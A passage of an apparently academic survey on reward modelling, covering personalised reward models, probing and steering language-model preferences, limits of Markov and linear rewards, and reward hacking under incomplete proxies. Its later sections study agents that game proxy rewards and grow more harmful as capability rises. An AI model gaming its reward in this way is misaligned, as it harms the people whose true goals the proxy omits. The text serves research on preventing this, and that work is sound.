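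The table gives accuracy for new users. PRISM contains conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. The Reddit users compared summaries of posts. The PersonalLLM users are simulated, and their preferences are weighted sums of ten reward models. The ideal-point method describes each user by the response they would like best and scores other responses by their distance from it.

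| Data and number of new users | Choices per new user | LoRe | One shared reward model | Variational preference learning | Ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 643 | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1,000 | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The PRISM result is the best evidence that shared features with personal weights are useful for real people, because ten percentage points is a large gain from about four choices. The gain on Reddit is small and comes from only 20 new users.

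Bose and colleagues also used features from a reward model that does not distinguish between people, but at least in PRISM, those features still contained some information about how people differ. This complicates Barreto and colleagues' explanation. The refitted layer may have failed partly because ten choices were too few to set so many weights. LoRe avoids this problem by using other people's choices to learn which few combinations of features matter.

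### Reading a language model's own preferences

A reward model predicts what people want from a response. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing this with a language model's own values, which they tried to measure. They took 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility m and a variance s² that best fit the choices:

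P(x preferred to y) = N((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²)),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Mazeika and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the utilities inside the models. A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to the hidden states of a trained network without changing the network. These probes took the hidden state after the model had read one outcome and predicted the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. As models got larger, the probes' accuracy approached that of utilities fitted separately to each outcome.

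A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract information about the model's choices from its hidden states, but not that the model uses this sum to choose. If fast work is both noisy and destructive, a probe could predict the parcel robot's damage from a feature that tracks noise, even if the robot's planning ignores noise. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time, so the utilities predict much, but far from all, of what these models choose freely.

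Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the hidden states along it and seeing whether the model's choices change. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this for choices between tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They fitted probes on 4,000 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. The correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Probes on a separate network that only encodes the task's text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

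They then added the probe's weight vector for Gemma to the hidden states for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% when the model was pushed away from it to 99% when the model was pushed towards it. The pushes were at most 6% of the typical size of a hidden state, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the direction can control choices, though it doesn't prove that the model normally uses it to choose. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

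The same probe weights track whatever the model's current persona favours, so a high score alone doesn't show whether a task is harmless. For Gemma's usual assistant persona, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil character, the order reversed, and pushing along the probe's vector made its answers more evil.

Steering does not always work, even when a probe predicts well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's own weight vector, changed the outputs but did not consistently improve accuracy. These tests were small, and they concerned correctness, which a model may be unable to improve even if its hidden states contain signs of an error.

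## Can human values be written as a weighted sum?

A weighted sum gives every change in the feature totals a fixed worth, whatever else is true. If delivering two more parcels with an extra half unit of energy is worth 1.9 points on a trip where nothing breaks, it is worth the same on a trip where everything breaks. People often don't value things this way. For example, a spare key is worth a lot to someone who has lost the original but almost nothing to someone who still has it.

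Suppose the parcel robot's customer pays one point per parcel but refuses the whole delivery if the robot breaks anything. The owner cares only about the payment.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Feature totals | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | (6, 0, 3) | 6 |
| fast | careful | (8, 0, 3.5) | 8 |
| careful | fast | (8, 2, 3.5) | 0 |
| fast | fast | (10, 2, 4) | 0 |

Switching from careful to fast work in room 1 changes the totals by (2, 0, 0.5), whatever the robot does in room 2. The switch raises the payment by 2 if the robot is careful in room 2, and by nothing if it is fast there. So w·(2, 0, 0.5) would have to equal both 2 and 0, which is impossible. A weighted sum can't even rank the plans correctly, because that would require w·(2, 0, 0.5) to be both positive and zero.

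More detailed features of each room don't help either. Even with a separate indicator for each combination of room and way of working, the gain from hurrying in room 1 is a single number that can't depend on what happens in room 2. Indicators can reproduce any reward for single steps, but this payment isn't a sum of such rewards.

The old weights, (1, −3, −0.2), still pick the owner's favourite plan, fast-careful, but they can lead to a bad choice when that plan is unavailable. If the goods in room 2 are certain to break, hurrying in room 1 gains the owner nothing, but the robot hurries anyway because doing so earns it 1.9 points.

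### Adding a feature for the combination

The owner can fix this by adding a fourth feature, which the robot computes at the end of the trip. It equals the number of parcels moved if nothing broke, and 0 otherwise. A weight of 1 on this feature and 0 on the rest gives exactly the payments in the table. Statisticians call such a feature an interaction, because it depends on a combination of other quantities.

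One drawback is that the robot has to remember what it has done. When it finishes room 2, it needs the number of parcels it moved in room 1, so "in room 2" no longer fully describes its state. On a longer trip, it has to keep a count of parcels and a record of whether anything has broken.

The robot also can't work out the new feature's expected total from the old ones. An even mix of fast-careful and careful-fast has the same average totals as an even mix of careful-careful and fast-fast, but the first mix earns an average payment of 4 and the second earns 3. An agent with stored successor features therefore has to learn an extra entry of ψ for every policy.

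The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations of values. Someone has to guess which of these matter, and demonstrations in which nothing breaks provide no evidence that breakages cancel the payment.

### Tasks that no reward for single steps can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of paths. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

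One of their examples resembles the two rooms. Suppose the owner wants the robot to work fast in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. With a separate reward for each room, the values of fast-careful and careful-fast add up to the same number as the values of fast-fast and careful-careful, so if the first two plans are both the best possible, the other two must be as well. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason, because an agent's position doesn't show which way it has been going.

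In another example, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can favor one over the other. This example is less troubling because *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcomes. The demand to be fast in exactly one room is still a counterexample under this interpretation.

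Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of these tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. They checked each set with linear programming, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The check is efficient but requires a complete model of the environment.

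### Priorities and thresholds

Many people would rank safety first and output second, so that no amount of output makes up for less safety. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules like this, which combine several rewards into one ranking of policies. They proved that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. If we treat each feature as one of these rewards, its expected total is an entry of μ(π). So if an owner ranks policies by their feature expectations in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce, no other Markov reward on the same states can reproduce it either.

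Strict priority is such a case. Suppose the owner wants as little expected damage as possible and uses parcels only to break ties. Compare a robot that is careful everywhere with one that works fast in room 1 and, with a small probability p, also in room 2. The owner prefers the careful robot for any p above zero. With a weight of 1 on parcels and −D on damage, the careful robot scores 6 and the faster robot scores 8 + 2p − 2pD, so the faster robot scores higher whenever p is below 1/(D − 1). A damage weight of −1001 therefore ranks the robots wrongly for any risk below one in a thousand. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't eliminate it.

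Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the owner wants as many parcels as possible while keeping expected damage at or below 0.5. The best policy is to always work fast in room 1 and to work fast in room 2 a quarter of the time. If the weights on parcels and damage are 1 and −1, this policy maximizes the weighted sum, but it ties with policies that work fast in room 2 with any other probability. For any other damage weight, the sum is highest when the robot either always or never works fast in room 2.

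Skalse and Abate proved similar results for judging a policy by its worst reward, and for counting how many rewards reach their targets. The exceptions are trivial, such as a threshold that every policy meets. They compare their theorem to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining a group's preferences. Harsanyi assumed that if two gambles give every member the same expected utility, the group must be indifferent between them, and concluded that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If features replace people, the assumption becomes that only the expected total of each feature matters. Someone who objects to a gamble even though its average damage is the same rejects that assumption.

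These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that if a task only requires one particular policy to be best, some Markov reward always expresses it, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

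### Risk, diminishing returns and keeping options open

A person may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists commonly model this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The guaranteed option is then worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, or about 1.66. The same curve describes diminishing returns, because the first point adds 1 to the value and the tenth adds only 0.16.

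Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, no new Markov reward has a total equal to the square root of the old total. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable paths the same way, their totals can differ only by scale and an added constant. The square root can't be reproduced because, under a curve, the worth of the next parcel depends on how many the robot already has.

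Environments in which only one path leads to each state are an exception. Each state then identifies the path that led to it, so a reward can apply any curve to the total. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward stops working in a different one.

Some wishes are about what could happen, whether or not it does. For example, an owner may want a robot to always be able to get back to its charger. In any one building, the designer can penalise every place from which the robot can't return, but Skalse and Abate showed that no ordinary reward expresses such a wish in every environment. A feature could express it if the robot used its world model to check whether a way back exists, because the feature would then change with the building.

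### Methods that drop linearity

Agents can still learn tasks like these. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and risk. They also suggest that if the owner's ranking is a smooth function of the expected totals, an agent could adjust its policy in small steps that increase the function's value. Such an agent loses the quick re-evaluation of stored policies that successor features allow.

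Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, found a way to keep it without assuming that the reward is linear in the features. Their agent predicts how often each combination of feature values will occur, with later steps discounted:

ξ(s,a,φ) = Σₖ γᵏ · P(the features after k steps are φ), starting in s with action a and following π.

It can then evaluate the policy for any reward function R(φ):

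Q(s,a) = Σ R(φ) ξ(s,a,φ), summed over all combinations φ.

Suppose an owner wants the robot to stay about a metre from the shelves. A weight on distance can only favour being nearer or farther away, but R can be highest at one metre. If the features take discrete values, R is equivalent to a weighted sum with one indicator for each combination of values.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested the method in a world of four rooms with orange and blue boxes and triangles. Each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an agent might gain from orange boxes and lose from orange triangles. Ordinary successor features did about as well as the new method when a weighted sum fitted the rewards closely, but earned less than half as much when the fit was worst. In a driving task with preferred distances from three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning, which transfers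 nothing between tasks.

Ordinary successor features can in principle handle such rewards if the agent learns features that capture the non-linear effects. In the four-room world, the two methods performed roughly equally when both had to learn their features. However, features learned from early tasks may not capture new kinds of non-linearity in later tasks, and relearning the features makes the stored ψ unusable.

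The new method has to handle every combination of feature ranges, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With 11 ranges per feature, three features have 1,331 combinations and ten have about 26 billion. In the driving task, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda avoided this by assuming that the reward is a sum of one curve per feature, which again leaves out interactions between features. R also still applies to one step at a time, so the customer who refuses broken deliveries remains a problem unless the features record what happened earlier in the trip.

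Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, use a weighted sum to describe what an agent does instead of what it wants. They represent a policy by d, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These numbers have to balance, because an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another one. The balance equations are linear, so every solution has the form

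d = b + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …,

where b and the basis behaviours B₁, B₂ and so on are the same for all policies. For the parcel robot, d has four entries, but the robot works once in each room, so two weights are enough. They can be the probabilities p and q of working fast in rooms 1 and 2. Given any Markov reward, the agent looks for the weights that maximise the total without making any entry of d negative. This is a linear programme, and the reward doesn't have to be linear in any short list of features, although in large environments the learned basis is only an approximation.

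A reward for single steps still can't express the customer's condition. If the robot makes its two choices independently, the average payment is (1 − q)(6 + 2p). This contains the product of p and q, which no such reward can produce.

Brantley and colleagues also assume linear rewards, but they compute the set of all feature totals that policies can achieve and can derive a policy for any point in it. An owner could therefore choose a point by any rule, including a threshold or a strict priority, and ask for a policy that reaches it. So far, the exact computation works only in small, known environments.

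### Is the appeal of a thought a weighted sum?

With enough memory and enough interaction features, even the refused delivery can be written as a weighted sum. Whether human values have this form therefore depends on which features we allow. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, proposes an answer based on the brain in *Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023). He argues that one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a number, its valence. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, another thought replaces it.

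Byrnes proposes that thoughts consist of many small pieces and that valence is roughly linear in them. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on your bed is a kind of weighted average of your valences for this bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed and fuzzy things. How much each counts depends on what you pay attention to. Similarly, someone who likes the moon will tend to like the thought of visiting it. So the features are the concepts active in a person's world model, and their valences are the weights.

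The brain learns the weights from experience. Innate drives, such as those concerning pain, hunger and the approval of others, sometimes directly make a thought good or bad. The brain also learns to predict a thought's valence from past cases, by something like temporal-difference learning. If opening a social media site often leads to a pleasant notification, the thought of opening it becomes more attractive. A later section covers the plan for AI alignment that Byrnes bases on this picture.

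The valence a person attaches to a concept doesn't by itself determine their opinion about what to do. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, though "capitalism" has a positive valence for one of them and a negative one for the other. They mean different things by the word, which largely cancels out the difference in valence. Comparing two people's weights is therefore misleading unless their features match.

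Byrnes himself raises a counterexample to the weighted sum. The more someone dislikes an enemy, the more they enjoy the thought of fighting that enemy. Similarly, a football fan likes the thoughts "my team wins" and "our rivals lose" and dislikes the thoughts "my team loses" and "our rivals win". If each thought's valence is a weight for the team plus a weight for the result, the two liked thoughts add up to the same number as the two disliked ones, so the first two can't both be positive while the other two are both negative.

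Byrnes suggests that the enemy "as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with its own positive valence. In terms of features, this is an interaction. But we can always find such a concept after seeing what somebody likes. If each thought has its own concept, any pattern of likes and dislikes is linear in those concepts, just as every reward is linear in indicator features. The claim that values are linear is informative about people only if we can identify their concepts without first asking what they like.

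In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote this part of the post and now claims only that the learned guess is roughly linear. An innate drive can override the guess, and then the actual valence need not be linear in anything. He thinks people enjoy an enemy's defeat because innate social drives override the guess in this way. Avoiding something bad may need no special explanation, because someone who plans to avoid traffic probably imagines clear roads. Byrnes says he has neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons to believe the guess is linear, but he is unsure of some details and thinks parts of the full answer may be dangerous to spread.

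The new version is easier to test, at least in principle, because a clear departure from linearity where no innate drive is at work would count against it. But it doesn't remove the difficulty. According to Byrnes, the guess is learned from actual valences, including overrides. If the fan's four thoughts regularly end in valences of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the best guess that is linear in team and result is 0 for all four. The fan would then not find the thought of a rival's defeat appealing until the override arrived. Fans do look forward to such defeats, so the guess apparently uses some compound concept, which again raises the question of where such concepts come from. The brain may learn them in order to predict events, before they acquire any valence. That would fix the features independently of the weights, but it needs evidence.

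Even if valence is linear, it differs from what people call their values. A smoker who wants to quit may find the thought of a cigarette attractive but the thought of wanting one unattractive. Byrnes would find out people's values by asking them, and he expects their answers to reflect how they want to see themselves more than how they act.

### Values that follow from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that people care about many things they never get a chance to show in their behaviour. An AI system that learns values from behaviour therefore has to predict the rest. Humans do this easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. The inference relies on more basic values, such as health, and on a belief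 about what scorpions do.

On this account, people reason their way to most of their values from other values and beliefs. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and the impact on another outcome x is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x and its absence. Suppose that Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If vaccination is worth nothing in itself, its value to her is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she learns that she is immune anyway, the value falls to 0.

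De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function loses this structure, because it records how much Miriam values being vaccinated but not why. A system that watches her get the injection may conclude that vaccination is rewarding in itself. It would then keep arranging injections after the flu had died out, and it couldn't infer that she would welcome an equally effective pill.

This argument counts more against putting weights on the wrong things than against weighted sums. An agent with a feature for flu, a weight of −100 on it and a good world model would value both the vaccine and the pill correctly, because its successor features would predict less flu. The formula is itself a sum over outcomes, so if two outcomes matter only in combination, as parcels and breakages do for the robot's customer, the combination has to be a separate outcome.

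Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx agree that values build on something more basic, but they differ on what the mind stores. In Byrnes's model, vaccination acquires a valence of its own, which can persist after the reason for it is gone. In de Font-Reaulx's model, the value of vaccination changes as soon as the belief supporting it changes. People may well value things in both ways, which would fit the picture-sequence experiments by Momennejad and colleagues.

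They also differ on how predictable human values are. De Font-Reaulx thinks human values have a rational structure that allows a system to predict from a small sample how people would judge unprecedented catastrophes. Byrnes doubts that moral reflection has a definite end point, because a person who comes to like a new way of thinking then uses it to judge everything else. If he is right, the weights would depend partly on the order in which a person considered things. He also expects lasting differences between people, because innate drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength.

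Separating basic values from beliefs raises a question that de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Suppose someone values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. A system that combines this person's basic values with its own, more accurate world model will conclude that smoking is bad for them, even though they want to smoke.

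## What happens when a feature that matters is missing and the agent optimises hard?

An incomplete list of features does not always do much harm. Suppose the true reward is never far from a weighted sum of the features the agent has:

r = w·φ + e, where |e| ≤ ε at every step.

Over a whole task, the discounted errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), so every policy's true value lies within ε/(1−γ) of w·μ(π). An agent that maximises w·μ(π) may overrate its own policy by that amount and underrate the truly best one by as much. Its loss is therefore at most

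2ε/(1−γ).

Abbeel and Ng similarly noted that an imitator that matches the expert's totals on an incomplete list of features can fall short of the expert by an amount of order ε, where ε is the largest error in any state from writing the true reward as a weighted sum of the listed features. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 20ε.

This bound is reassuring only if ε is small everywhere the agent can go. For the parcel robot without a damage feature, even the best-fitting weights miss the owner's reward for fast work by 3 points in each room, so ε is 3. Over two undiscounted steps, the bound allows a loss of 12 points, twice the difference between the best and worst plans. Regression doesn't reveal ε, because it measures average error on a sample of states, and an optimising agent may reach states outside that sample.

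### Teaching risk

The bound above treats all errors alike. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measured how much a particular gap in the features matters to a particular set of values. In their model, the true reward is w\*·φ with w\* of length 1, but the learner receives Aφ instead of φ. The matrix A may delete some features or blend several into one. Some changes in the features then make no difference to what the learner receives. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, and the teaching risk is the most that such a change can be worth:

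ρ = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

This equals the length of the part of w\* in the invisible directions. It is 0 if the learner misses nothing that affects the reward, and 1 if it misses everything that does.

For a robot without a damage feature, the invisible direction is (0, 1, 0). The owner's weights (1, −3, −0.2) have length 3.17, so the teaching risk is 3/3.17 = 0.947. If the robot lacked only the energy feature, the risk would be 0.063.

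Suppose the owner demonstrates fast-careful, with totals (8, 0, 3.5). The robot registers 8 parcels and 3.5 units of energy, and it can match both by working carefully in room 1 and fast in room 2. The owner then gets 1.3 points instead of 7.3. When a learner matches everything it can observe, its loss is at most ρ times the distance between the two sets of true totals. Here the distance is 2, so the bound is 0.947 × 2 × 3.17, or 6 points. The owner loses exactly that much because the two plans differ only in damage.

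Haug and colleagues' theorem also covers learners that match the observed totals only approximately. If the mismatch is below ε, then

loss < ε/σ + ρ·D,

where D is the greatest distance between the true totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a visible direction. To prove it, split the difference in true totals into a visible part and an invisible one. The visible part has length at most ε/σ, or the learner would have noticed a larger mismatch, and since w\* has length 1 it can't cost more than that. The invisible part is no longer than D, and each unit of it costs at most ρ.

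More demonstrations can't reduce ρ, but a different demonstration can limit the harm. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this policy from one that alternates between the first two. A teacher who instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour gives up some reward, but the worst the learner can then do is alternate between the middle cell and the one on its left.

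The alternative is to teach the learner a new feature, for example by adding a sensor. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks, from a fixed set, the feature that lowers the teaching risk most. For a robot that knew only about parcels, the damage feature would cut the risk from 0.949 to 0.063, while the energy feature would cut it only to 0.947. In 100 random grid worlds, this rule did clearly better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which took far more computing time. Learners often did well even when the risk was high, especially when future rewards were discounted little, because knowing about one distant reward was then enough. The method's weakness is that the teacher has to know both the true weights and what the learner can't observe.

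### Why more capable agents lose more

Maximising a weighted sum of features doesn't keep an agent close to something a person did, the way matching a demonstration does. The feature totals that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and a weighted sum over that solid is always highest at a corner. A feature with no weight takes whatever value it has at that corner.

Suppose the robot's weights on parcels and energy are right, but its score leaves out damage. The score it maximises is then a proxy for the true score. Suppose the robot later learns to work recklessly, which moves 16 parcels, causes 8 units of damage and uses 6 units of energy.

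| Plan | Totals | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | (6, 0, 3) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| fast-careful | (8, 0, 3.5) | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| careful-fast | (8, 2, 3.5) | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| fast-fast | (10, 2, 4) | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| reckless | (16, 8, 6) | 14.8 | −9.2 |

Before it learns the reckless plan, the robot chooses fast-fast and earns its owner 3.2 points. Picking one of the four plans at random would earn 4.3 on average. With the reckless plan available, the proxy score rises to 14.8 and the true score drops to −9.2.

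New abilities enlarge the set of achievable totals, so the highest proxy score can only stay the same or rise. The true score behaves the same way if the agent maximises it directly. With a weight of −3 on damage, the robot would reject the reckless plan and keep its 7.3 points. If the proxy leaves out a feature that matters, the plan the agent switches to can be far worse, by the true score, than its old one.

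Pan and colleagues found this pattern in trained agents. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes their result that more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. The true reward doesn't always fall, because a new ability can also happen to help. If the robot learned to pack goods so well that fast work broke nothing, the missing feature would not harm the owner.

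### When any omission is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete proxy is bound to end badly. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them.
- All attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The agent's proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L.
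- The agent eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or without limit if there is no maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Under this assumption, an agent optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, for any u, however low, as long as some missing attribute can fall far enough. In the proof, one state in the set has the highest proxy score, but the same exchange, lowering a missing attribute and raising an included one, gives a feasible state with a higher score. An agent that keeps improving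 the proxy therefore has to leave the set. They also proved the converse, that if one of these sets is unbounded, an agent could optimise some incomplete proxy without this loss.

The condition typically holds when each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the others or adds less utility. It can hold even when utility is a plain weighted sum. In their example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. An agent that maximises revenue plus engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. The loss stops there because a negative amount of diversity would also use up resources under this constraint. Losses can be unlimited only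 if lowering a missing attribute keeps freeing resources however far it falls.

Real omissions may not meet these assumptions. For example, the robot's features also leave out the colour of the parcels, but moving more parcels never involves repainting them. The model applies when the missing feature conflicts with what the agent pursues, as keeping goods unbroken conflicts with moving parcels quickly.

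One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy weights its included features correctly. But someone has to list what the agent must leave alone, and that list is as hard to complete as the list of features.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender, the scarcest attribute is the most sensitive. If people always put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and replace them as the world changes, utility rises at every step until the included attributes are no more sensitive than the most sensitive one left out. This requires an agent that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and lets them change its objective, a condition discussed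 in a later section. If the agent might destroy a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information people would have to give a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent one that maximised an arbitrary reward would probably rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

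They measure what the proxy conveys about the true reward in bits. To reach a safety threshold V†, the proxy has to convey at least

(1/p) · D(V†, V₀)

bits. Here V₀ is slightly above the true reward expected from maximising an arbitrary objective, and D measures how different two coins are whose chances of heads are V† and V₀. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. It matters because people don't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so they have to describe many.

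With V† = 0.5, V₀ = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. Reward models learn from far more data than that. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger figures, because one outcome in their coding agent example is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Describing it could take terabytes, and a safe objective might need millions or billions of them.

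The bound also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help the agent predict the reward of another. Weighted features make such predictions possible. If people's values were a weighted sum of 20 known features, 20 weights of 16 bits each, or 320 bits in total, would determine the reward of every outcome. Marklund and colleagues allow groups of outcomes to share a reward, but they treat the groups as independent and leave other kinds of generalisation to later work. Their result therefore has little bearing on an agent with the right features. It does suggest that the features have to contain most of the information, and that a few hundred well-chosen weights can't compensate if they don't.

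They also proved a more hopeful result. However few bits a proxy may convey, some proxy of that size, optimised to a limited degree, does better than a policy chosen with no information. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding the right degree of optimisation.

### How the true score turns down

Training moves a policy gradually, so the true score can rise for a while before it falls. This pattern fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. It represents a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, like the feature totals, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Once we ignore the parts of a reward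 that no policy can affect, the difference between a proxy and the true reward is an angle, and at 0° the two rank all policies the same way.

Training roughly follows the steepest path uphill. Inside the solid, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow that face. The new direction still improves the proxy but may be more than 90° from the true reward's direction, in which case the true reward falls. The path bends further from the proxy's direction at each new face, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as training goes on.

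Suppose the parcel robot's owner has a damage weight of −1.5, and the robot still has no damage feature. It starts by working fast with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.2 in room 2, for a true score of 6.70. Extra speed improves the proxy equally in both rooms, so training raises both probabilities together, to 1 and 0.4, and the true score rises to 6.86. The probability in room 1 can't rise further, so the robot then speeds up only in room 2, and the true score falls to 6.20. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is 75°. With the original damage weight of −3, the angle is 110° and the true score falls from the start.

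Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments with up to 512 states, including grids, trees and random transitions. They made proxies by blending a random true reward with another random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell after reaching a peak. That figure describes random rewards, and a proxy missing an important feature could do better or worse.

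If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, the geometry tells them when to stop. As long as the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, it can't be more than 90° from the true reward, whichever reward within θ of the proxy that is. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector. The robot's path may turn by at most 15°. It turns by 45° when it reaches the limit in room 1, so training stops there, at 6.86.

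The rule prevented every fall in the tests, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any permitted reward would begin to fall, even if most would keep rising. If the robot's owner didn't mind damage at all, stopping would lose 1.1 points out of 9.2. The protection may also fail if the designer's θ is too small.

### Staying near known behaviour

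The same problem arises with language models, because training against a reward model can move a model's responses outside the range that people judged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with a reward model trained to imitate a "gold standard" reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the gold-standard score rose and then fell as training continued, though less sharply with larger reward models and more data.

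The usual penalty for moving away from the original, or reference, policy is meant to limit this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a version by Laidlaw and colleagues, who assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never reaches, and a strong optimiser may reach them.

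If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, a new policy's gain in true reward over it is at least

r·P − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − P²).

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its visits differ from the reference policy's. Subtracting P² removes the part of the change that lies in the proxy's direction, leaving under the root only change that has no effect on the proxy reward. With r = 0.5 and P = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.07 if χ² is 1.25, but allows a loss of up to 0.37 if χ² is 2.

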